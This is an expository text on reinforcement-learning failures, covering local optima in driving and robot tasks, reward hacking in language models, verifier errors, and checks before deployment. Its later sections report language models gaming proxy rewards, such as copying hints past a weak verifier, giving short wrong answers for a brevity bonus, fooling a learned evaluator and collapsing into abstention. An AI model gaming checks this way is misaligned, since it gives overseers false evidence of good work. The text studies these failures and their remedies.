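Later work has achieved far lower collision rates with PPO in more complicated tasks. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to control every simulated car in scenes from real traffic. In 10,000 new scenes, on average 0.44% of the cars in a scene collided and 99.8% reached their goals. This still amounted to a crash about once every 30 minutes. The policy did much worse in unusual situations. When the researchers placed goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, only 53.5% of the cars reached them. Another 15 minutes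 of training on the same 13 scenes raised this to 100%.

Gigaflow averaged more than 3 million km of simulated driving between incidents. It trained for about a trillion steps, 25,000 times as many as the 40 million in the obstacle experiment. The tasks and collision measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results show that using PPO does not always lead to frequent collisions.

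Low collision rates in training can also be misleading. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained a PPO policy for 100 billion steps in traffic made up of copies of itself. It almost never caused a collision in that traffic, but its collision rate was about ten times higher among cars controlled by a standard rule-based model. This second rate did not fall steadily with more training. The training had not covered other kinds of drivers, and a bad local optimum is an unlikely explanation because the policy avoided nearly all collisions in the traffic it trained in.

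In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's approach but got worse results. They attribute this partly to faults in the reward, such as the lack of an incentive to stop at stop signs.

### Damage that accumulates over a career

Some harm builds up gradually from the actions that earn the most reward at first. *Completion vs Optimality* (Maass and Janzen, 2026) studies this problem with a simulated bricklayer who works from age 16 to 65. Each year, the policy divides the worker's time among seven activities and sets the effort for each. Laying blocks earns the most reward but also damages the knee most. The knee tissue's preservation score starts at 1 and declines faster once it falls below 0.6. The career ends early if block laying makes up less than 15% of the worker's time over five years.

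PPO failed in all 20 runs to complete the career, and the worker left at age 28 on average. To study effort separately, Maass and Janzen fixed the division of time at good values and trained only the effort levels, adding simulated careers for planning. All ten runs then reached age 65.

Eight of the ten runs settled on nearly the same policy, in which effort starts at its maximum and then steadily declines. These eight runs ended with a tissue preservation of 0.52, compared with 0.79 under *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the last year to find the best effort for every combination of age and damage. The 95% confidence interval for the share of runs that end this way is 0.44 to 0.97, so the true share could be less than half. All eight reached maximum initial effort within the first 10,000 steps, about 1% of training.

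A simplified model may explain why this happens so early. A worker chooses between full effort and 5% effort. In the first year, full effort earns about 1 and 5% effort earns about 0.17, a difference of 0.83. If the worker chooses later efforts at random, the extra damage from full effort in the first year lowers the expected reward by at most about 0.083 in each later year. With fewer than ten later years, the first expected gradient must therefore favour full effort.

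Full effort is clearly right in a one-year career, so this does not prove that the first update is a mistake. The condition also does not cover the main experiments, which used training careers of 13 to 49 years. The same policy still dominated at every length, with the same final tissue score. In the full simulator, damage has no effect on reward until it passes a threshold, so hard work appears harmless in the early years.

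Starting closer to the better policy helped, but not reliably. When Maass and Janzen set the initial effort to about 20%, four of ten runs avoided the usual outcome, compared with two before. The other six returned to maximum initial effort early in training. Maass and Janzen had specified before the experiment that at least six escapes would confirm their explanation and three or fewer would refute it. Four fell between these thresholds, so they call the result "nuanced".

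The tissue score is also an imperfect measure of the optimality gap. Maass and Janzen argue that it rises with return among workers who complete their careers. But working less preserves more tissue and earns less reward. In one run with the lower initial effort, the worker ended at 0.85, above the dynamic-programming result, by working less than the lowest effort the dynamic program considered. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence of early commitment to a damaging policy than of exactly how much return that policy loses.

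Maass and Janzen repeated the test with a simulated basketball player over 20 seasons. Four of ten runs settled on early maximum effort, a proportion with a confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.74. Those four ended with tissue preservation of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for dynamic programming. Three other runs ended at about 0.71, and the remaining three at 0.85. Both tests use the same simulation engine with different activities and settings, so an error in the engine could affect both.

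### Penalties that teach a robot to stay still

A penalty for collisions can create a bad local optimum by discouraging a robot from moving before it has learned to steer. In a constructed example, a robot chooses whether to stay put and earn 0 or cross a room. A safe crossing earns 10 and a collision costs 100. If p is the probability that the robot crosses, and c is the probability of a collision when it does, then

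J = p(10(1 − c) − 100c) = p(10 − 110c).

The slope in the direction of p is 10 − 110c, so training discourages crossing as long as c is above 1/11, or about 9%. The slope in the direction of c is −110p, so the less often the robot crosses, the more slowly it learns to steer, and it gets no more practice once p reaches 0.

Suppose the robot initially collides on 30% of crossings. With small steps of equal size for both parameters, it learns to cross safely if p starts above 0.21 and to stay still if p starts lower. Raising the penalty to 1,000 raises this threshold to 0.29. With a penalty of 20, crossing is worthwhile from the start, so the robot no longer gets stuck staying still, but the lower penalty also gives it a weaker incentive to eliminate the last few collisions.

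Cornelisse and colleagues describe a similar problem in simulated driving. Early in training, a car that moves at random is much more likely to hit something than to reach its goal. The algorithm then makes acceleration less likely, and the cars can learn to stay on the road without heading for their goals. A large enough entropy bonus can keep them moving until they reach some goals. Another option is to remove a crashed car without deducting points, so that it loses only the chance to reach its goal.

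Other researchers report the same tendency in robots. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, notes that learned planners often freeze in crowds because nearly every movement looks risky. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), an inspection robot kept turning on the spot until time ran out, even though the penalty for running out of time was the same as for a collision. An extra penalty for staying in one place for more than three steps helped it leave such local optima. For the same reason, *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a crash penalty of 500 with a small reward for movement.

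Delaying the collision penalty can also help. *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first lets the robot explore freely while a separate network learns to predict collisions. It introduces the penalty only in the second stage, when the robot can use these predictions to avoid obstacles. The paper reports better collision-free navigation than with an ordinary penalty.

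An overly cautious policy can be unsafe as well as unproductive. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a single policy that could drive aggressively, normally or cautiously. The aggressive setting had the most collisions, but the cautious setting had slightly more than the normal one. They suggest that hesitation in dense traffic can provoke dangerous interactions.

The same trap exists for language models that are allowed to decline to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) analyses training that penalises wrong answers and gives zero reward for abstaining. Once the model rarely answers, the reward gradient nearly vanishes, as described earlier for rare answers, and so does the gradient of the KL penalty that normally keeps the model close to the base model.

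That penalty is also too small to rule out abstaining on every question. Suppose the base model answers 90% of questions and loses 0.2 points per question on average. A model that never answers has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, from the base model. With a penalty weight below about 0.087, it scores better than the base model, although a model that answered only the questions it usually gets right would score better still.

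### Penalty size and hard limits

Safe reinforcement learning often aims to maximise return while keeping expected harm below a limit. A common training method subtracts a penalty from the return when expected harm exceeds that limit. *CSPO* (2026) explains why the penalty's size is hard to choose. A smooth penalty, such as a quadratic one, generally gives the exact solution to the constrained problem only as its weight goes to infinity.

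For example, suppose a robot's return is 10x, where x is the amount of risk it takes, and the limit is x = 1. With a penalty of ρ(x − 1)² above the limit, the best policy takes a risk of 1 + 5/ρ. A weight of ρ = 10 lets the policy exceed the limit by 50%, while ρ = 1,000 reduces the excess to 0.5%. But at x = 2, the larger weight makes the slope of the return minus the penalty −1,990, compared with +10 for the return alone. A few episodes that happen to go this far over the limit can then dominate an update. *CSPO* warns that large weights can make gradient estimates noisier and policies too conservative.

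*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes an incentive for safe behaviour within the limit that gradually becomes a penalty as the policy crosses the limit. This is meant to avoid an abrupt change at that point.

The bricklayer experiment shows that a soft penalty can make a policy worse. During training, Maass and Janzen let careers continue when block laying fell below the 15% limit, but subtracted 1 point for each such year. In the actual task, where breaking the rule still ended the career, workers trained this way left at age 24.7 on average, earlier than the 27.8 for ordinary PPO. Half of the 20 runs ended at age 21, the earliest age at which the rule could apply. Many policies had moved almost entirely away from block laying. This may be because the penalty is the same at a share of 14% as at zero, so it does little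 to steer policies back towards the limit.

A hard limit can also separate two good policies. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 6 for steering left around an obstacle and 10 for steering right, but hits the obstacle if it goes straight. A strict limit on collisions forbids the steering angles in between, so a robot that starts out steering left cannot learn to steer right through small permitted changes. A large collision penalty creates a valley in the return at those same angles. Policy noise can smooth a narrow valley, but only by letting the robot collide during training.

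Whether this local optimum exists depends on the policy class. If the robot could choose between left and right at random, it could gradually increase the probability of going right without ever steering straight ahead. A policy with one average steering angle and some noise around it has to move that average through straight ahead to get from left to right.

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) proves that its penalty method converges to a global optimum even though the objective is non-concave in the policy's parameters. The proof assumes *strong duality*, which means that the constrained problem has the same best value as a version that replaces the constraints with a suitably weighted penalty for violations. The number of samples required grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the allowed error, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a million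 times as many samples. The result covers policies that explore as widely as possible within safety limits, so it does not guarantee global convergence for every task with a collision penalty.

### Penalties that make crashing worthwhile

Penalties can also teach a policy to crash if crashing ends the episode. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, gains 10 for reaching the goal and loses 20 for crashing. An untrained robot that needs 50 steps to reach the goal scores −40, so it does better by crashing at once, which scores about −20. A skilled robot could reach the goal in 15 steps and score −5, but training can settle on crashing before the robot learns to finish in fewer than 30 steps, the point at which reaching the goal scores higher.

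*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) found this effect when it added an artificial fear signal to an agent's reward. One version of the signal was slightly negative at every step, which made it optimal to end the episode quickly, even by dying. Another version triggered fear too easily, so the agent avoided frightening states altogether and reached its goal less often.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports a more extreme failure in a robot arm that had to move between pillars. In preliminary runs, collisions ended the episode, and the policy without an added safety term reached a collision rate of 100%. The reward subtracted the distance to the goal at every step, so colliding early may have increased the total reward by preventing further deductions, but these runs do not establish the cause. In later runs, episodes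 continued after a collision, and the reward also subtracted a penalty for each step inside a pillar.

A risky policy is not necessarily a local optimum. In *C-STEP* (2026), an agent trained with PPO took a narrow, fast path through a maze. An agent trained with an additional reward for keeping its options open took a wider, longer path and collided less often. This resembles the route example, but the additional reward may have changed which path was best instead of helping the agent find the best path.

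*BXRL* (2026) describes a case where riskier driving earned more reward. A simulated car trained with PPO first learned to slow down and keep to the right lane, which raised its survival rate from 4% to 85%. It then learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the loss from additional crashes. Gradient ascent was improving the return throughout, so a better optimiser would not have made the car safer.

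In a small problem, computing the best policy can show whether a bad behavior is optimal under the reward or the agent failed to learn a better one. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) does this for Q-learning, which learns action values instead of following a policy gradient. A pit near the start gave a reward of 5, and the agent ended in the pit in all ten runs. The best policy for the same reward went past the pit to a more valuable goal. The agent's episodes had ended in the pit too early for it to learn the way to that goal.

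## When the reward itself is wrong

A policy can do harm because training failed to maximise its reward, as with the delivery robot that kept to the short route although the detour earned more. It can also do harm when training does maximise the reward, if the reward is wrong. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they train on a *proxy reward*, such as a score from automated tests, which may differ from the *true reward*, meaning how much they actually value the behaviour. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

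Local optima and a faulty reward can offset each other, because a better optimiser finds more of the behaviour the faulty reward encourages. Suppose the junction robot's kitchen is dusty only because the robot knocks over a plant there and vacuums up the soil. Always turning right is still the global optimum of the proxy, with a return of 10. A robot stuck at the local optimum gets a return of only 1 but leaves the plant standing.

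*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues that explains why faulty proxies are so common. A proxy is *hackable* if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. The theorem applies when the policy class includes some policy and all its near neighbours, as it does when training can adjust the action probabilities freely. Every proxy is then hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards rates every policy the same. But the theorem proves only that a harmful switch exists. Whether training makes that switch depends on the starting policy and the optimiser.

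### A plateau that keeps a model honest

In a constructed example, a model can respond to a task in three ways. Honest work has a proxy reward and a true value of 0.8, cheating has a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 0, and idling has 0 for both. The model initially works honestly with probability 0.6, cheats with probability 0.01 and idles with probability 0.39, so its average proxy reward is 0.49.

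The exact softmax gradient with respect to the logits is +0.186 for honest work, +0.005 for cheating and −0.191 for idling. With a step size of 1, the first update lowers the probability of cheating from 1% to 0.95%, even though cheating has the highest reward, because the logit for honest work rises much more. The same mechanism causes coverage collapse in language models, but here the response that becomes less likely is an undesirable one.

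| Updates | Honest | Cheating | Idling | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1.00% | 39% | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.95% | 31% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 93% | 0.54% | 7% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| about 2,000 | 99.9% | 0.08% | 0.04% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| about 7,500 | about half | about half | under 1% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 8,000 | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% | 1.0 | under 0.01 |

Once idling has almost disappeared, cheating slowly becomes more common again. It returns to 1% at about update 7,250 and passes 50% less than 300 updates later. A developer who stopped after 5,000 updates would have an almost perfectly honest model and no sign that further training would make cheating common.

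Honest work is a plateau here, not a local optimum, so it only delays cheating. A stronger optimiser shortens the delay. With the natural policy gradient and the same step size, cheating overtakes honest work after 21 updates, and the true value never rises above 0.76. Better exploration can also shorten the delay when training estimates the gradient from samples. At its rarest, cheating has less than a one in five chance of appearing in a batch of 256 responses, and a bonus for trying unusual responses would raise that chance.

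### When cheating is the easier habit

Poor optimisation can also favour cheating. Suppose honest work and cheating both earn a proxy reward of 1 and idling earns 0, so a model could get full reward by always working honestly. The model starts with 5% honest work, 15% cheating and 80% idling. The gradient strengthens each rewarded response in proportion to its probability, so the gap between cheating and honest work widens. With small steps, by the time the model earns the reward 99% of the time, it cheats in 96% of its responses and works honestly in less than 3%.

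In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove a general result for GRPO with average updates. When two responses have the same reward distribution and a third earns less, the policy converges to whichever of the two was more likely at the start. If honest work scored slightly higher than cheating, exact gradients would eventually lead the policy back to honest work, but only after a plateau at cheating.

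In this case, better exploration helps, and so does a starting model that does honest work more often than it cheats. The same intervention can therefore improve or worsen true performance, depending on which behaviour is rare at the start and which has the higher proxy reward.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Training with verifiable rewards depends on a program or model, the *verifier*, that decides which responses to reward. A *false positive* is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct one that it rejects. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse random errors of both kinds under GRPO. The outcome depends on *Youden's index* Y, which is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong ones that it accepts. If w is the probability of a wrong response, its average rate of change is

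−η · (Y/σ) · w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct and 30% of wrong responses has Y = 0.6, so w falls towards zero. Noise slows learning without changing where it ends. If Y is negative, the model learns to be wrong from every starting point between 0 and 1. Rad and colleagues added random errors to the tests for Python tasks and trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose when Y was positive and fell when Y was negative.

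This result assumes that all wrong responses have the same chance of acceptance, which isn't true in the cheating example. If its rewards are acceptance rates, the verifier accepts 80% of honest responses and at first only 2.5% of wrong ones, because nearly all the wrong ones are idling. As idling disappears, cheating makes up a larger share of the wrong responses. Y turns negative once cheating is more than four times as common as idling, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

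Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study such systematic errors. Their verifier accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which they call *hacks*. Let a be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Under exact gradients, log(q/(1 − q)) changes at the rate

a(1 − a) · [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² ].

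Each s is the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the log probability of hacks (H), correct responses (G) or rejected responses (N). The term with q is never negative, and it grows as hacks become more common, so hacking can reinforce itself. The other term is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses.

With one response of each kind and separate parameters, the bracket equals 2q − 1. The hacked share then grows only if it starts above one half, as it does in the example with 5% honest work and 15% cheating. Shared parameters can lower this threshold. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness kept improving when the initial hacked share was 0.1, rose and then fell when it was 0.3, and fell throughout when it was 0.5.

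They also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. The researchers first taught the model to copy the hint, using demonstrations, 30% of which copied it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Because the model already knew the shortcut, the experiment shows that training can amplify a shortcut, but not that a model would find one unaided.

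Evidence from an ordinary test suite is more reassuring. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 programming tasks. Zhang rewarded one version of each model using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using about a hundred extra tests per task. Zhang trained each version of the main model five times, for 400 steps each time. The version with stronger tests finished 0.2 percentage points ahead on held-out tasks. The upper 95% confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

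In the main model, the original tests rewarded 2,821 false positives. Zhang judged about 48% of these to be actually wrong code, while others reflected flaws in the extra tests. But the share of false positives did not grow during training, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which adding systematic errors caused results ranging from plateaus to collapse.

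The results probably differ because some shortcuts apply more widely than others. Copying the hint worked on every prompt in the digit task, so each success reinforced the same behavior. The wrong programs in Zhang's study were specific to their tasks. The largest group of errors contained 55 different programs and showed no sign of deliberate exploitation. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or much longer training.

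### Rewards that conflict when combined

Developers often add a reward for something easy to measure, such as brevity, to a reward for correctness. Li and colleagues show that this can fail even if both rewards are accurate. In their model, one action always earns the secondary reward, while another earns the main reward only some of the time. If a response gets equal credit for earning either reward alone, the first action has the higher expected total reward. GRPO then converges to that action from every starting policy, and the starting policy affects only how long this takes.

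During that delay, training can appear to be working. In one calculation, the model starts with a 45% chance of taking the main action, a 5% chance of taking the secondary one and a 50% chance of earning nothing. Exact policy gradient first makes the main action more common, then less common, and the secondary action reaches a 99% chance after 19,637 updates. If correctness counts for 90% of the true reward and brevity for 10%, the true reward eventually falls to 0.19, compared with 0.83 for always taking the main action.

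Li and colleagues found the same pattern in language models trained on maths problems with a bonus for answers shorter than 200 tokens. When asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, which is 4, Qwen3-1.7B replied with only "Answer: 1". The table shows results for the larger Qwen3-4B on held-out problems.

| Training reward | Solved within 4 attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
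| None (base model) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

Reducing the weight of the secondary reward was not a reliable fix. In another test, the researchers rewarded negative answers, although the correct answer was negative in only about 5% of the problems. With a weight of 10% on this reward, Qwen3-4B kept almost all its accuracy. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B answered nearly every problem with a negative number at every weight tested, and lower weights only delayed this collapse.

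### Self-confirming traps

Even with a correct reward, a policy can create conditions that make a better alternative look bad. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that must represent more features of its surroundings than it has internal dimensions. The best way to save space is to let features overlap if they rarely occur together, but which features occur together depends on what the agent does.

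In the simplest task, the usual action has a return of 0. The alternative would have a return of 0.5 if the network separated two features, but the current network has merged them, so the actual return is −0.5. Each policy update therefore makes the alternative rarer, which further weakens the pressure on the network to separate the features. An agent that starts with less than about a 44% chance of choosing the alternative ends up never choosing it, even though the network always fits the agent's own data as well as possible.

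Shi and colleagues found that results similarly depended on the starting policy when they trained neural networks with PPO. With limited capacity, only 4 of 100 runs that started with a low probability of the better action ended up favouring it, while all 100 that started with a high probability did. With enough capacity, every run favoured the better action. On a longer task, temporarily starting episodes at later stages improved the final return in all 20 pairs of runs. They also tested remedies on standard control tasks and the game Crafter, but not on language models. The gains on those tasks do not prove that overlapping features were the cause.

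A related problem can arise when a language model's reward comes from its own answers. A common method samples several answers to a question and rewards those that match the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that training then converges to whichever answer was most likely at the start, right or wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-3B gave the final answer 0 to unrelated science problems and received full reward because all its samples agreed. One response included the correct answer, 68.4 grams, in its working just before the final 0.

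Majority votes can still be useful for a while. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that one such method raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of maths problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. It argues that errors in the votes can partly average out, so the updates resemble those from correct labels. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that accuracy improved at first, then collapsed just as the model's agreement with itself rose sharply.

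Collapse can be harder to reverse than to prevent. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. In one set-up, an exploration bonus that prevented collapse in a model with varied answers was too small to rescue a model that had already collapsed.

### Limiting, redirecting or repairing

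One response to a faulty reward is to limit how much training optimises it. In the cheating example, stopping after about 2,800 updates gives the highest true value, 0.799. A KL penalty can also help. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the policy that maximises the proxy reward minus the penalty has a true value of 0.76, but with a weight of 0.05 the true value is only 0.42. Resetting the reference model removes this protection, since even with a weight of 1, cheating overtakes honest work after 21 rounds of exact optimisation.

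Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that learned reward models are more accurate where the objective is flat. They found that resets led training to flatter regions, where rewards were more accurate. They also penalised large gradients directly, which improved ratings of the model's responses and stopped it from exploiting a model that judged its maths answers. Both methods rely on the reward model being more accurate in flat regions, so they don't protect against a flaw that also exists there.

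Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argue that the direction of updates matters more than their size. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its weights changed. Then, during reinforcement learning on maths prompts that contained a loophole, they allowed weight changes only along those directions. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole.

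| Method | Highest | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Another method that favours flat regions | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Five permitted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

This is evidence against relying on flatness alone, but it comes from a preliminary workshop paper on one model and one type of loophole. Restricting the directions too tightly may also stop the model from learning useful skills that the clean examples did not cover.

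Repairing the reward addresses the cause, but how much this helps varies. Zhang's stronger tests removed 8.4 percentage points of inflated reward but barely improved the resulting models. In the experiments on combined rewards, giving credit for brevity only to correct answers prevented most of the damage. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the judgements of an evaluator that the model eventually learned to fool. Stopping training early avoided the collapse but left the flaw in place. Supplying the evaluator with correct answers for just 1% of prompts kept training stable.

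### What the training record cannot show

These remedies all need some information about the true reward, either to work or to be checked. In the cheating example, the proxy reward rises throughout, so it cannot show when to stop or how strong a penalty to use. Stronger tests, correct answers, and the clean examples used by Deng and colleagues all provide this information.

Moya and colleagues prove that this limitation is general. Two situations can have the same verifier, prompts and starting model, even though every accepted response is correct in one and some are hacks in the other. Because training uses only the verifier's decisions, it produces the same responses, rewards and gradients with the same probabilities in both. A monitor that sees only this record therefore can't distinguish the two situations, and no automatic correction based on that record can be guaranteed to reduce hacks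 without also reducing correct responses.

A researcher can establish from the proxy reward alone that a policy is a local optimum of the training objective, that a rare response is getting rarer, or that the starting probabilities decide which of two responses takes over. But calling any of these outcomes safe or harmful requires a judgement about what is wanted. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false positive if the designers wanted valid reasoning. Or suppose that, in Li and colleagues' model, no response can earn both rewards and the main action succeeds half the time. Always choosing brevity is then reward hacking only if correctness is worth more than twice as much as brevity.

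Moya and colleagues therefore add *audits*, which reveal whether selected accepted responses are correct. Their correction pushes the model away from the hacks found in audits without changing the immediate growth of the verifier's acceptance rate. In the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Their guarantee assumes that the audits cover every hack the model might produce, and they leave the case of few and unreliable audits to future work.

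## Checking a learned policy before deployment

Developers can rarely prove that a neural-network policy is globally optimal, but they can compare its return with that of other policies and measure how often it fails. These are separate measurements, because a robot can be far from optimal and never crash, or optimal for its reward and still crash regularly.

### What a small gradient proves

For problems with finitely many states and actions, the gradient-domination inequality turns the remaining slope G(π) into an upper limit on the optimality gap. If G(π) is 0.001, the distribution mismatch coefficient is 1,000 and γ is 0.99, the limit is

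1,000/(1 − 0.99) × 0.001 = 100.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, every return lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is also 100, so the small slope does not rule out any possible gap. To guarantee a gap of at most 1 point, G(π) would have to be no more than 0.00001.

The coefficient also depends on the best policy, which the developer doesn't know. The proof by Agarwal and colleagues contains a sharper inequality that partly avoids this problem:

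optimality gap ≤ max_s d*(s)/d(s) × G(π).

Here d(s) is the current policy's occupancy in training, which the developer can measure. The best policy's occupancy d*(s) is unknown but cannot exceed 1. If the current policy spends at least 0.1% of its discounted time in every state, the ratio d*(s)/d(s) is at most 1,000, and the same slope of 0.001 now guarantees a gap of at most 1 point. But no policy can meet that condition in a problem with more than 1,000 states.

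G(π) also differs from the gradient with respect to a network's weights, because it lets the action change separately in each state. For example, the robot that could not tell its two rooms apart is at a local optimum when it always goes left, but G(π) is 0.48 there. With a coefficient of 2.2 and γ = 0.8, the original inequality bounds the gap at 5.3, and the true gap is 4.2.

G(π) is hard to measure accurately because it requires the advantage of the best action in every state. With γ = 0.99, a G(π) of 0.001 means that these advantages average 0.00001. If a single estimate is typically off by 10 points, measuring an average that small takes about a trillion estimates.

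### Agreement between training runs

Several runs that end with the same score may all have reached the same bad local optimum, since close agreement suggests only that the optimum's basin is large. In the bricklayer experiment by Maass and Janzen, the final tissue scores of the eight similar runs varied by only about 0.001, while dynamic programming scored 0.271 higher.

More training runs give a better chance of finding a small, good basin. If each run reaches it with probability p, n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

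| Chance that one run reaches the good basin | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

The developer usually doesn't know p. Even if ten runs all end the same way, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that the next run will end somewhere else is 26%. Restarts also help little if every starting policy has almost no chance of success, as in the task that required 20 correct choices in a row.

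The developer must then recognise the good run. Suppose 28 delivery robots learn a short route with a 1% crash risk and an expected return of 5 per trip, while one learns a safe detour with a return of 8. In a test of 100 trips, each short-route robot has a 37% chance of never crashing, which would give it an average return of 10, so about ten of them will appear better than the detour robot. With 5,000 trips per robot, the chance that any short-route robot scores as well as the detour robot is below one in a thousand.

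### Reference policies and upper bounds

If another policy's return is 3 points higher than the learned policy's, the learned policy's optimality gap is at least 3 points. Failing to find a better policy doesn't prove that the gap is small, because proving that requires an upper bound on the return any policy could achieve.

| Reference | What it can reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming on a reduced problem | the exact optimum of that problem | the reduction may leave out something important |
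| Classical controller | a missed solution that engineers already know | it may be poor outside the conditions it was designed for |
| Human demonstrations | better behaviour that training did not find | people may have different information and abilities |
| Upper bound on return | the largest possible optimality gap | a loose bound says little |

Dynamic programming is practical when a few variables describe the problem. Maass and Janzen computed their reference in under two hours on a single processor. With ten grid values per variable, three variables give 1,000 combinations, but twelve give a trillion.

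A fair reference must also have the same choices and information as the learned policy. The dynamic program in the bricklayer experiment had direct access to the accumulated damage, while the learned policy received a signal that was uninformative until the damage was fairly advanced. A performance gap between such a reference and a learned policy can reflect missing information as well as poor optimisation. One run also beat the dynamic program, so the reference was not an upper bound on performance.

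A developer can compare the learned policy with a classical controller, which is often easier to obtain than a second trained policy. For the robot following a line along a wall, linear-quadratic control gives a lowest cost of 1.59s² from distance s. Without training again, the developer can tell that a learned controller with a cost of 3.73s² is clearly poor. The comparison is less informative if the real robot slips or its motors reach their limits, because the linear model ignores both.

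Human demonstrations can help distinguish an optimisation failure from a faulty reward. If a recorded human trip earns more reward than the learned policy under the same conditions, training has probably missed a better policy. If the designers prefer the human trip but it earns less reward, the reward is probably wrong. When outcomes are random, a single trip is not enough to support either conclusion.

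Assigning a number U(s) to each state s can give an upper bound on the return of any policy. If, for every state and action, U(s) is at least the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected U of the next state, then no policy has an expected discounted return above U(s) when starting from s. For costs, reversing the inequality makes U a lower bound.

In the two-room problem, let U be 2 in the left room and 0 in the right room:

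| Room | Cost of choosing left, then U | Cost of choosing right, then U | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 | 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Right | 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 | 0 + 0.8 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

No action has a total below U, so no policy can have a cost below 2 from the left room or below 0 from the right one. Since 60% of episodes start on the left, the lowest possible average cost is 1.2. Always choosing right achieves this, so it is globally optimal.

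The same check is hard in a large problem because the inequality must hold in every state. If it fails by up to 0.1 in some states and γ = 0.99, the bound loosens by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points.

A simpler upper bound is the best return an imaginary agent could earn with information the real one lacks. In the earlier example of two identical-looking corridors, an agent that knew which corridor it was in could earn 10, while the robot's best policy earns 1 by staying out of both. That policy is 9 points below the bound even though the robot cannot do any better.

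### Measuring the failure rate

A developer can test safety without knowing the best possible return. A policy that fails with probability p on each independent trial completes n trials without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000, that probability falls below 5% at n = 29,956. About 30,000 failure-free trials therefore support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials, and one that allows two needs about 63,000. Good policies can also fail the test. A policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

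The trials must resemble the conditions in which the policy will be used. Repeating one route 30,000 times gives little evidence about other routes, and a test in a simulator measures the failure rate only under simulated conditions. Such a test can miss failures like those of the simulated cars that drove well among copies of themselves but collided about ten times as often among other drivers.

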